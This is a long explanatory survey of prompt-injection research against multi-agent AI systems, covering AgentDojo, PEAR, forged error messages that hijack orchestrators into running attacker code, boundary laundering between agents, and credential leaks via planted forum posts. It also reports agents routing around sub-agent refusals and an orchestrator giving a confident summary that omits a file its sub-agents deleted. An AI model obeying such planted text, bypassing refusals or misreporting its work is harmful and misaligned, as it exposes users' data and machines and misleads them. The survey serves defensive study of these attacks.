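# Adaptive prompt injection against systems of planning and acting agents

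## How planning and acting agents work together, and how injected text reaches them

In a prompt injection attack on software built around a language model, the attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. This is possible because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any web page it is asked to summarise as a single stream of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places the attack in an old family of security flaws. A familiar example is SQL injection, where a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem by setting the structure of the query before adding the visitor's input. The same method does not work for prompt injection because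 natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so several recent defences try to separate trusted from untrusted text outside the model.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, so a successful injection can do more harm than the bad answer it would produce from a chatbot. A tool is a function that ordinary software carries out, such as fetching a web page, reading a file or sending an email. The model receives a description of each tool, writes a call to one of them, gets the result back as text and uses it to choose the next call, until it determines that the task is finished. Many agents also have memory, which is text saved from earlier steps that the software later adds to the model's input. The language model an agent runs on is called its backbone model, and agents with quite different jobs often share one.

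### The division of labour

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for systems of this kind, describes a common arrangement with two roles. The planner turns the user's goal into a list of sub-tasks, and the executor carries them out by calling tools. The planner then checks what has changed and plans again if necessary. The agents can have separate memories or share one, or the system can give memory only to the planner or to neither agent. In the benchmark's tests, memory helped the planner a good deal and the executor hardly at all. Shared memory poses a particular security problem because each agent reads whatever the other saves there.

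Some systems add a critic, a model that checks the plan or its results against the user's goal. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) tests a critic that reads the goal, the plan and the executor's outputs, and labels them together as aligned, drifted or unsafe. Such checking loops are common. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) lists one, called evaluator-optimizer, among three patterns that cover most production uses. According to Wang, most deployed systems run the planner, executor and critic on the same backbone model because it is cheaper and simpler.

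An orchestrator is a planner that also decides, step by step, which agent acts next. The agents it instructs are called sub-agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) distinguish between data, which is the content that agents produce, and what they call metadata, which consists of status reports, error messages and notes on progress. The orchestrator uses the metadata to choose its next step. A simpler system can call its agents in a fixed order and ignore the metadata, but then it cannot recover when a step fails, and recovery is the main reason to use an orchestrator.

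### One request, followed through

Suppose a user asks a system to summarize a web page and email the summary to a colleague. The system has a planner, an agent that reads pages, an agent that sends email, and a critic.

1. The planner reads the request, along with descriptions of the agents and tools it can call on. The request counts as trusted. Outside text can already enter here, though, if a third party wrote one of the tool descriptions or if the user pasted in something copied from elsewhere.
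2. The planner tells the reading agent to fetch the page and summarise it. The planner's output becomes the reader's instruction.
3. The reading agent fetches the page. Outside text enters, and this is the main door: whoever wrote the page, or left a comment under it, wrote part of what the agent now reads.
4. The reading agent sends back a summary and a short report on how the job went. Nobody would call this an instruction, but the planner reads it before deciding what happens next, so wording from the page can now influence the plan.
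5. The planner tells the sending agent to email the summary to the colleague. Output becomes instruction again, and this time the instruction contains wording that came from the page.
6. The sending agent looks up the address and sends the email. Outside text can enter through the address book or the mail service's reply.
7. The critic compares the outcome with the original request. It reads the plan and the agents' outputs, so whatever survived from the page reaches it as well.

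If the system has memory, text from step 3 may also turn up in some later and unrelated task.

Steps 4 and 5 occur only in systems with several agents. At step 4, whoever wrote the page may be able to change the control flow, which is the order in which the system calls agents and tools and the choice of which ones it calls. A planner that fixed the whole plan at step 2 could not be influenced this way, but it also could not adjust the plan later. Triedman and colleagues describe the sub-agent in this position as a confused deputy, the security term for a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into using it on the outsider's behalf.

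*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely matches step 5. An orchestrator asked one agent for job applicants' details from a database, summarised them, and asked a second agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. Each sub-agent treats the agent that calls it as its user, so when the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request, text from the database reached the sending agent inside what looked like a user's instruction. When the database contained planted text, the sending agent added an email to an outside address, while the other two agents' plans did not change. In this process, called boundary laundering, untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when one agent passes it to another.

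The attacker never has any of the system's permissions. They can only write text, so an attack works only if an agent with those permissions acts on it.

### Direct and indirect, static and adaptive

In direct prompt injection, the instructions arrive in the user's own turn, typically because the user is the attacker. Early work assumed this. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in content that a model reads while working for another person. The paper demonstrated the attack against Bing's GPT-4 chat and code-completion tools. It listed the delivery routes as pages that a search will find, emails sent to an assistant, code in public repositories, images, and memory that carries the text into a later session. A more recent benchmark, *LivePI* (2026), has a similar list that adds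 group chats and replies from online services.

The two kinds of injection can overlap. Greshake and colleagues noted that an attacker can get a well-meaning user to copy and paste the planted text, which then arrives in the user's turn. In systems with several agents, the two kinds routinely overlap. In the example above, text on the web page is an indirect injection for the reading agent, but by step 5 it is in the sending agent's equivalent of the user's turn. To deal with this, Narisetty and colleagues treat everything as untrusted except the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's direct input. The untrusted material includes stored memory and what other agents have written.

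Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack uses the same text against every target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text to suit the target or its defence, usually after seeing earlier attempts fail. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that only adaptive attacks can test a defence properly. They sort attackers by what each can see. Some see the whole model, including its internal numbers, some see the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, and others see only its finished output. An attacker who plants text on a web page and waits may see even less.

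In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared known attacks with new ones written for a specific model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time. A red team (testers who play the attacker) then wrote new attacks using one set of office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the success rate rose to 81% and that the new attacks also worked in settings they weren't written for. A defender who had tested only the known attacks would have underestimated how vulnerable the model was. The model is long out of date, so neither figure describes current systems.

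CAISI also repeated a set of attacks 25 times each, unchanged, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Because a model's output varies from run to run, an attacker who can easily retry benefits from persistence even without adapting the attack.

### AgentDojo

CAISI ran these tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. Several of the studies discussed here use it or borrow from it. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each setting has its own tools, a list of user tasks (such as paying a bill or counting today's appointments) and a list of injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Planted text can go in certain places in the simulated data, such as the body of an email. A test case pairs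 one user task with one injection task from the same setting. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, Slack has 21 and 5, travel has 20 and 7, and banking has 16 and 9, for a total of 629 cases from 97 user tasks.

After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated world to see whether the bill is paid and whether the attacker's money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model as judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too. They report three numbers:

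- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing that the attacker wanted.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

A low attack success rate is meaningful only alongside the agent's utility, because an agent that does nothing also resists every attack. A low rate can also reflect incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. Average success rates also obscure large differences between attacks. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel task that required two unrelated malicious actions never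 succeeded.

In 17% of cases, the tools that the user's task requires are also enough to carry out the attack. The same is true of the web-page example, because an agent that must send one email has the tool to send another. Removing unnecessary tools does not help in such cases.

AgentDojo has changed since 2024, as its designers intended. CAISI repaired faulty scenarios and added attacker goals such as running a downloaded program. By June 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counted more than 900 combinations. Dong and colleagues took their user tasks from AgentDojo and dropped some that no system ever completed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues extended it to systems of several agents. Results reported on AgentDojo may therefore come from rather different tests.

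### What the attacker may touch

Studies differ in what they let the attacker control. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tests a six-agent system that analyses financial documents, and lets the attacker use any input that at least one agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition its researchers ran, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compares planting the same text in two different places.

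| Study | What the attacker controls | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Triedman and colleagues | Web pages and files | Attacker's code runs, or user data leaks |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Marked places in tool outputs | Attacker's goal achieved in the simulated world |
| Sakib and colleagues | One tool's output or its description | AgentDojo's checks |
| Dziemian and colleagues | A fixed part of one outside source | Harmful action, in most scenarios also hidden from the user |
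| Wang | Text added to the planner's input | Critic labels the result drifted or unsafe |
| Paul and Nandy | User input, documents, tool outputs, database records | An agent acts outside its permitted scope |
| Dong and colleagues | User prompts, planner–executor messages, system prompts | Checks specific to each attacker goal |

The attacker in the last row has far more access than the one in the first. Someone who can rewrite an agent's system prompt has already broken into the system, whereas anyone can publish a web page. *AgentSecBench* (2026) does not allow its attacker to change the system prompt. Both choices are reasonable, since an insider or a compromised server is a real possibility, but a success rate from one setting predicts little about the other. Narisetty and colleagues note that disputes over how well a defence works are often disputes over what the attacker can do.

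The third column causes as much trouble as the second. Wang's rate counts plans that the critic flags, so an attack that changes the plan without being flagged lowers the rate. AgentDojo has no critic and scores only what happened. The denominators also differ. Paul and Nandy ran every attack on three models and report the highest of the three rates. The competition produced 8,648 successes from about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. Contestants requested judging for only about 68,000 of those attempts, and dividing by that number gives 12.8%.

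Comparisons within a single study are safer, but a ranking of models can still depend on where the injected text appears. Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models on AgentDojo, placing the same text in either a tool's output or its description and keeping everything else fixed. The order of the two models reversed in 35 of the 78 pairs. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Testing only outputs did not hide a large weakness in most models, as it understated the higher of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. But a buyer choosing between Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 on the usual test, which uses tool outputs, would have picked Gemini-3-Flash, which is far more vulnerable than GPT-4.1 to text in tool descriptions.

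## False error messages that redirect an orchestrator

An orchestrator usually learns that a step has failed from a sub-agent's report, for example that a page would not load or a file would not open. It then tries another tool or calls a different agent. In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues showed that an outsider can forge such a report. They planted false error messages in files and web pages and had multi-agent systems read them. The systems were built with AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, which are software frameworks for assembling language models into teams. In many runs, the system tried to repair the supposed fault by running the attacker's code on the user's machine, a form of control-flow hijacking.

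### From a file to the orchestrator's next decision

The attack works because these systems mix data with metadata (the status reports that the orchestrator uses to choose its next step). In conventional software, a function that opens a file returns the contents and the error code separately, and nothing written in the file can set the error code. A sub-agent returns data and status reports as prose, often in the same message, so the orchestrator can tell them apart only by their wording.

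Suppose a user asks for a summary of a file, and the orchestrator sends a file-reading agent to fetch it. The file opens normally, but it contains text that resembles an error message, saying that the contents are unavailable until someone runs a certain piece of code. The reading agent has no tool for running code, so it cannot follow the instruction and only reports what it found. The orchestrator takes the false error as the agent's account of how its task went, rather than as the contents of the file, and concludes that the step failed. It then looks for an agent that can fix the problem and calls the one that runs code. That agent receives the instruction from its orchestrator, as it does all its instructions, and carries it out.

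The reading agent never disobeys anyone in this sequence. An agent can reliably ignore orders in a document and still accurately report its contents. This helps explain the finding by Triedman and colleagues that the attacks could succeed even when the individual agents resisted both direct and indirect injection.

The hijack can also work without a central orchestrator. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (Trail of Bits, 2025) rebuilt the arrangement in a fourth framework, Google's Agent Development Kit, which gives agents a tool for transferring work to one another. There, the web-reading agent handed the job directly to the code-running agent. In another demonstration, a planted page led the reading agent to save in its memory a false user preference about how to handle code, and the hijack took place later, when the user sent the agent to a different page. These demonstrations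 show that the weakness extends beyond the three original frameworks, but Trail of Bits did not report success rates or name the models.

### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem is much older than language models. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The compiler had been given the permission for a different purpose, but it had no way to check which purpose a given write served.

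*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways agents make the problem harder. A language model decides what to do, so the decision depends on wording and partly on chance. Authority passes down a chain of people, companies, agents and services, any of which can lose track of the limits on that authority. The attacker's request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas the compiler's user had to make an explicit call.

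In the paper's worked example, a user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The orchestrator passes this to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user had only given permission to read. The sub-agent's credentials are valid, so the payment goes through. The payment service can check who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

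Models are poorly prepared to catch this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers do not generally train models to question the user's authority, and a sub-agent's user is the orchestrator. Peters-Gill and colleagues draw the general rule that information should not become more trusted just because it has passed from one agent to another.

Some direct evidence suggests that dividing work among agents can make a model easier to fool. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents on the same tasks, keeping the model, tools and attack fixed. In one test, an emailed link led to a fake Amazon login page at a non-Amazon address. In the team, one agent did the shopping and another held the user's passwords. GPT-5.4 gave up the password in 11% of runs when working alone and 69% when working as a team, because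 the agent holding the passwords supplied them when the shopping agent asked. The other three models gave up the password in at least 92% of runs under both arrangements, so a team could do little worse than a single agent.

The confused deputy also helps explain why a sub-agent's refusal did not always stop the system. A chatbot's refusal normally ends the matter. In an orchestrated system, the refusal is another message for the orchestrator to read, and it looks much like a report of a broken tool. The step is still not done, and the orchestrator's job is to get it done. It can rephrase the request or give the work to another agent that has not seen the reason for the refusal. Triedman and colleagues print transcripts in which a sub-agent refused and the system continued anyway. One begins with an ordinary injection rather than a false error, so the weakness lies in how orchestrators handle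 refusals generally. These individual cases show that this can happen, but not how often.

### The results on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT

Triedman and colleagues wrote their false errors in three formats and paired each with two wordings of the user's request. They ran every combination ten times, or sixty runs for each model and type of input, such as local files or web pages. The backbone models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both released in 2024 and now several generations old.

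They also ran two baselines. In the first, the planted text was an ordinary indirect injection that called for the same kind of harmful action without the false error. In the second, the user directly asked the system to run the code. This second baseline is useful because a system that readily runs dangerous code for its user has less protection once an attacker gets it to treat a request as the user's.

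The ordinary injection succeeded in 0 to 1% of runs. With GPT-4o, web attacks using false errors led the system to execute the attacker's code in 58 to 90% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. Some combinations of model and orchestrator reached 100%.

The paper's averages across models need a correction. For web attacks it gives a range of 45 to 64%, but the AutoGen averages in its summary table do not match the results that it lists model by model. The web and local-file figures appear to have changed places. The researchers tested AutoGen with three orchestrators, and recomputing the averages from the individual results gives the following:

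| AutoGen average across models | First orchestrator | Second orchestrator | Third orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web attack | 67% | 70% | 77% |
| Local-file attack | 58% | 64% | 58% |

The correction raises the top of the web range from 64% to 77% and leaves the bottom, MetaGPT's 45%, unchanged. This makes the attack look stronger. It also shows that AutoGen was more vulnerable to web pages than to local files, the opposite of what a reader might conclude from the summary table.

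With sixty runs and a true rate of 60%, chance can shift the measured rate by about 12 percentage points in either direction, so small differences between individual results deserve little attention. The gap between the false errors and the ordinary injection is far too large to be explained by chance.

In MetaGPT, the odd case, the attack succeeded in 45% of runs, while the user's direct request succeeded in 50%. The false error therefore made planted text almost as effective as the user's own words, which is a serious failure. But the figures also suggest that something other than the disguise limited the attack's success, since MetaGPT carried out even the undisguised request only half the time.

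### How much of the effect comes from the error message

A false error message differs from an ordinary injection in several ways at once, and any one of them might account for most of the gap. It looks like the output of a machine. It also supplies a reason connected to the user's own task, which seems to be stuck until someone makes the suggested repair. And the repair is work for the orchestrator to assign, whereas an ordinary injection is aimed at whichever agent reads it. Triedman and colleagues varied the format of the error and the wording of the user's request, but every version was still an error report with a repair attached. The experiment therefore does not quite show that models obey error messages and ignore commands.

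Research on single agents has not settled the question either. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) compares several framings, including appeals to authority and offers of help. The framing closest to a false error presents the planted request as a natural continuation of the agent's current task, and the paper lists this framing as untested.

The best controlled evidence comes from an experiment without an attacker. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) studies the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. Many of these tools are thin wrappers around older web services, and their error messages were written for human programmers. Xu and Wu collected 3,001 such messages from 150 widely used MCP servers and found that 949 included a next step, such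 as running a command or changing a setting.

They then replayed benchmark tasks up to a chosen tool call, made the call fail, and let the agent continue from there with different error texts. The hijacking study lacks this kind of comparison, in which only the text changes. In September 2026, they tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the much newer GPT-6 Astra.

In one set of tasks, the agent's login had expired. When the error message gave only the cause, the agents logged in again and recovered 82% of the time. When Xu and Wu added one sentence with a terminal command that the agents could not run, recovery fell to 45%. The agents still had a login tool that would have solved the problem, but most of those that failed simply stopped. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate dropped the most, from 75% to 6%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 76% to 58%. Xu and Wu connect this to statements by OpenAI and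 Anthropic that their newest models give more weight to written instructions.

When the fault was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field or an amount in the wrong unit, the agent could see what to change, and recovery stayed within four points whatever the error message contained. The wording made a difference when the agent had no other evidence about what had gone wrong. An orchestrator reading a sub-agent's report also lacks that evidence, because it did not open the file and cannot see whether the error was real.

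So a single sentence in an error message can steer a current model, even when it contains no pressure or deception. This supports the idea that the hijacking attack succeeds partly because of the suggested repair. Astra's 69-point drop does not measure how easily an attacker could hijack it, though, because Astra failed by stopping and handing the problem back to the user, which would often be the right outcome in an attack. The agents also did not accept every suggestion. When the message on an expired login named a tool that they had but that would not help, recovery was 81%, almost the same as with no suggestion.

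Training a model to be more suspicious of errors has limits. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves that if an agent receives exactly the same information in a situation where an action is appropriate and in one where it is not, no policy can get both right. An orchestrator that cannot distinguish false errors from real ones will therefore either act on some false ones or fail to recover from some real ones. The theorem does not prove that every system faces such a pair of situations, and a trusted source of further information removes the difficulty. For a false error in a file, that source often already exists. The software that opened the file has a record that it opened correctly, but the orchestrator reads a sub-agent's prose account instead.

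### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment on recent models. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated control-flow hijacking on models from 2026, but in a different kind of system. The closest test of an error followed by a planted repair is a second attack by Malla and Siby, who used CrewAI with two versions of Claude Sonnet and two of GPT-5.

In their scenario, a user asks the system to buy something, and the shop returns a session error at checkout. One agent searches for a solution and finds a forum post that the attacker has planted. The system follows the post's advice, saving the user's live session credentials to a file and uploading the file to the attacker's site. Unlike in the 2025 attack, the error came from the shop itself, so only the remedy was false, and the user had told the system in advance to look online for fixes and apply them if anything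 went wrong. An agent that followed the forum post was doing roughly what its user had asked, which makes the success rates hard to compare with those on AutoGen.

In the table below, each percentage for a single agent or a team combines 36 runs, some with ordinary instructions, some with added security rules, and some in which the agents wrote out a plan first. The last column combines the single-agent and team runs.

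| Model | One agent leaked credentials | Team leaked credentials | System warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% | 0% |

Based on the logs, lost context may explain the large difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the team, the agent that handles files saved the credentials and returned control to the agent that had called it. When the request to upload the file arrived, the file agent no longer had the context showing that the file was sensitive. A single agent would have had both steps in its context.

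The result for GPT-5.2 was the opposite. In 22 of the 26 failed attacks on GPT teams that Malla and Siby examined, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed. These attacks failed because of an error that could also have stopped the team from completing a user's task, not because the team was more careful.

The last column shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 94% of runs, yet it leaked the credentials in 32% of runs overall. These add up to more than 100%, so the system must have done both in at least a quarter of runs. Malla and Siby looked for the warning in the system's final answer, which came after the upload. As with the refusals on the older models, recognising an attack somewhere in the system was not enough to stop it.

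Adding security instructions cut the leak rate to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both alone and in a team, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 when each worked alone. The Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 teams still leaked, and the GPT-5.2 team's leak rate hardly changed. Making the agents plan first did not help. The GPT-5.2 team's leak rate rose from 33% to 75%, although with only twelve runs in each condition, that is a rise from four leaks to nine. In some logs, planning had strengthened the agents' belief that the attacker's task was a genuine requirement.

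Malla and Siby also built an attack that has no single-agent equivalent. Two planted websites led one agent to hand a task back to the agent that was waiting for it, and CrewAI crashed because it could not resolve the circular delegation. The attack succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50% with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which identified the second request as suspicious in 92% of runs. In every run without the added security instructions, however, Sonnet 4.6 had already disclosed its role in the team to the first website.

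## Whether it matters more to reach the planner or the executor

The false error messages passed through an agent that could only read files and hijacked AutoGen by changing the orchestrator's decisions. An attacker could also target whichever agent holds the tools instead of the planner. Anyone deciding where to put a defence needs to know which attack does more damage. PEAR, a benchmark by Dong and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to measure this. They conclude that the planner is the more damaging target. Their results on GPT models support this, but those on Gemini models barely do. Their attacker can also write directly into the system's internal messages, which few real attackers can do.

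### How PEAR makes the comparison

PEAR has 84 user tasks: 14 in banking, 17 in Slack, 20 in travel and 33 in an office workspace. It also has 120 attack tasks, 30 for each setting. In each setting, ten aim at a harmful action, such as setting up a recurring payment to the attacker, ten at leaking private data, and ten at exhausting the system's resources, for example with a flood of calendar entries.

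The planner can inspect the simulated world but not change it. It writes a numbered plan that names each tool and the values to give it. The executor's system prompt tells it to carry out the steps exactly, in the given order. The executor then reports back, and the planner can write a new plan.

To attack this loop, Dong and colleagues paired every user task with the ten harmful and ten privacy tasks from the same setting, which gives 1,680 combinations. They left out the exhaustion tasks because injected text makes a run longer whether or not the attack works. They added the attack text at one of three points:

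- **Planner start:** the planner's first input, which contains the user's request.
- **Executor start:** the message that carries the plan to the executor.
- **Executor end:** the message that carries the executor's results back to the planner.

In other runs, they added it to the system prompt of either the planner or the executor.

For these attacks, PEAR assumes that the attacker has broken into the channel between the two agents or can edit their system prompts. Text planted on a web page would instead arrive in a tool's output, and the planner would see it only if the executor copied it into its report. PEAR does not test whether an outsider could get text into the system this way, so its rates measure only how often an attack works once the text is in place.

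Dong and colleagues compared PEAR's four memory settings (separate, shared, planner-only and none) only on ordinary work. They ran every attack with separate memories, so PEAR doesn't show whether shared memory helps an attack spread. On ordinary work, a GPT-5 planner with a GPT-5-mini executor completed 70% of tasks without memory and 87% when only the planner had it. One Gemini pair completed 80% of tasks instead of 58% when the executor shared the planner's memory.

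### Connecting text for each model family

An attack task inserted into the middle of a message looks out of place, so Dong and colleagues wrote short passages by hand to connect it to the surrounding text. They wrote one for each combination of channel (messages or system prompts), attacker's goal (harmful action or privacy leak) and model family (GPT or Gemini). For harmful actions sent through messages, the GPT passage presents the attack as an extra requirement from the user. The Gemini passage presents it as having more authority than the user and adds advice on what to do if a name or address doesn't exist.

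The injection is adaptive only in a limited sense. Its wording suits a model family, but it stayed the same for every task and at all three points in the loop, and nobody revised it after a failed attempt during the tests. An attacker who revised it after failures might succeed more often.

GPT and Gemini models received different injected passages, so a difference between the families may come from the wording. A passage that claims to add to the user's request fits naturally beside that request, at planner start, but looks odd in a report from the executor. Some of the planner's apparent weakness on GPT may come from this better fit.

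It isn't clear how much the passages help. The paper says they substantially increase success, but in its own comparison for harmful tasks, the success rates are 85.0% and 85.8% on the GPT pair and 83.5% both times on the Gemini pair.

### The rates at each point

| Where the text went | GPT, harmful action | GPT, privacy leak | Gemini, harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner start | 82.03% | 72.73% | 88.62% |
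| Executor start | 60.56% | 52.88% | 85.40% |
| Executor end | 76.10% | 57.44% | 77.92% |
| Planner's system prompt | 84.41% | 69.51% | 85.20% |
| Executor's system prompt | 70.90% | 62.11% | 85.18% |

On GPT models, attacks that start at the planner outperform attacks that start at the executor by about 20 percentage points for both goals. On Gemini models, the gap for harmful actions is 3 points, and it disappears when the attacker edits the system prompts.

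The GPT comparison changes the model as well as the role, because the planner ran on GPT-5-mini and the executor on GPT-5-nano, a smaller model. The Gemini comparison used Gemini-2.5-flash for both roles. In *INFUSE* (2026), a separate benchmark of indirect injection, attacks compromised GPT-5-nano in 8.4% of runs and the full GPT-5 in 26.3%. Using GPT-5-nano may therefore have lowered the success rate of attacks that started at the executor in PEAR, either because the model followed the injected text less often or because it could not manage the attacker's task without a planner to break it into steps.

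The Gemini comparison is cleaner because only the role changes, although rates near 90% leave little room for a difference. Attacking a system with GPT-5-nano as planner and GPT-5-mini as executor would help separate the effect of the role from that of the model. Dong and colleagues ran that pair on ordinary tasks but not under attack. It completed 49% of them, compared with 72% with the roles swapped, so a weak planner lowers completion of ordinary tasks more than a weak executor does.

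### Do a planner's errors spread?

According to Dong and colleagues, the gap arises because a corrupted planner distorts the breakdown of the whole task, which carries the error into every later step, while a corrupted executor spoils only its current sub-task.

The paper counts executor-end injections as attacks on the executor, but the planner reads the added text before deciding whether to plan again. If reaching the planner matters more, these injections should succeed more often than those at executor start. They do on GPT models, by 16 points for harmful actions and 5 for privacy leaks, but on Gemini models they succeed less often, by 7 points. Perhaps the Gemini planner had often marked the task as complete by then and did not plan again, but PEAR records only the final outcome, so it cannot show where a failed attack stopped.

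In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simulated robots to measure separately how often the plan adopted the attacker's goal and how often the robot achieved it. The attacker changes part of the text that describes a robot's surroundings, such as an object's location, but not the user's request. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the planner, 99% of plans adopted the attacker's goal, but the robot achieved it only 46% of the time. Many plans failed because an object was out of reach or the robot could not perform a required action. Both figures cover only tasks that the system could complete without an attack.

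A more resistant planner made no difference to the final result. GPT-5.6-luna adopted the attacker's goal in only 79% of plans, yet the robot still achieved that goal 46% of the time. A measure of how much a plan changes, such as the one in Wang's PlanFlip, would not show this. But office software has fewer physical obstacles than a kitchen, so an agent there would probably carry out more of a corrupted plan.

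False information given only to the planner can make a task fail. In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026), the attacker falsifies the descriptions of available agents that the planner uses to divide up the work. The share of tasks completed fell from 84% to as low as 37%. This drop shows that errors spread from the planner to the executors, but a task can fail without the attacker getting what they want.

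Executors might catch a harmful plan if they could see its purpose. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* that some designs prevent this. They gave harmful requests, mostly as user prompts, to systems running on GPT-4o and recorded which agent refused. In the Magentic-One framework, the orchestrator gives its web agent one small action at a time, such as clicking a button. On a set of harmful web tasks, no agent refused in 66% of Magentic-One's runs, compared with 30% for LangGraph, whose sub-agents receive larger pieces of the job.

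These figures do not support the explanation well, though it is plausible. LangGraph's planner stopped 52% of the tasks, and Magentic-One's stopped 3%. Among tasks that got past the planner, sub-agents stopped about a third in each framework. Most of the difference between the frameworks therefore came from the planners, not from what the sub-agents could see.

Which agent catches a harmful request also depends on the model. On another set of harmful tasks, LangGraph's planner stopped 79% of them with GPT-4o and 43% with Qwen3-30B, a smaller model. With Qwen3, the sub-agents stopped most of the tasks the planner missed, so the whole system stopped 80%, compared with 83% with GPT-4o.

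An attack can also succeed without changing the plan. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which an orchestrator sent a sub-agent to a page containing an instruction to delete a file. The sub-agent deleted the file and returned the page's content as requested. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify the work, fetched the same page, confirmed that the content was correct and carried out the deletion too. The orchestrator then gave the user a confident summary that did not mention the missing file. This was only one run, but it shows that an agent added to check the work can follow the same planted instruction.

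### What an outsider can reach

An outside attacker's chance of success is the chance that the injected text reaches an agent intact, multiplied by the chance that it works if it does. PEAR estimates only the chance that it works. If its harmful-action rates for GPT models (82.03% through the planner and 60.56% through the executor) held for an outside attacker, the executor would be the better target whenever the text was more than about 1.35 times as likely to reach it as to reach the planner. For Gemini models, the threshold would be about 1.04.

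Executors read the web pages, files and emails, so text from outside will often pass that threshold. The true threshold is probably higher, though, because PEAR's executor-start text, unlike text on a web page, is part of the plan the executor is told to follow. Still, in the six-agent system Paul and Nandy tested, attacks through outside content succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 18% for input that imitated system formatting to fool the orchestrator.

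The answer also depends on how the agents are connected. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), a compromised agent succeeded 65% of the time at the hub of a six-agent network and 24% at its edge, which fits the idea that central agents matter more. *MESA* (2026) corrupted one communication channel at a time and found an average attack success rate of about 35% when customer-service agents formed a chain and 10% when they formed a dense mesh. The agents' roles also affect the result. When *ACIArena* (2026) changed the roles but kept the connections fixed, an attack that had nearly always worked became largely ineffective. PEAR tests only one layout, with one planner and one executor.

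### Are more useful systems more vulnerable?

Dong and colleagues also conclude that systems that do their ordinary work better are easier to attack, probably because a model that follows instructions well also follows harmful ones. The evidence comes from three configurations in each of two model families:

| Planner and executor | Utility | Harmful tasks | Privacy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini | 69.4% | 81.0% | 73.0% |
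| GPT-5, GPT-5-nano | 72.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 71.8% | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro, Gemini-2.5-pro | 64.2% | 87.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro, Gemini-2.5-flash | 69.0% | 93.0% | 80.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, Gemini-2.5-flash | 64.4% | 83.5% | 73.5% |

The three GPT systems differ by less than 3 points in utility, and the error on a single measurement is between 2 and 4 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. Two of the Gemini systems have almost the same utility, and which of them is more vulnerable depends on the attacker's goal. The remaining Gemini system scores clearly higher on all three measures, but one system is not enough to establish a trend.

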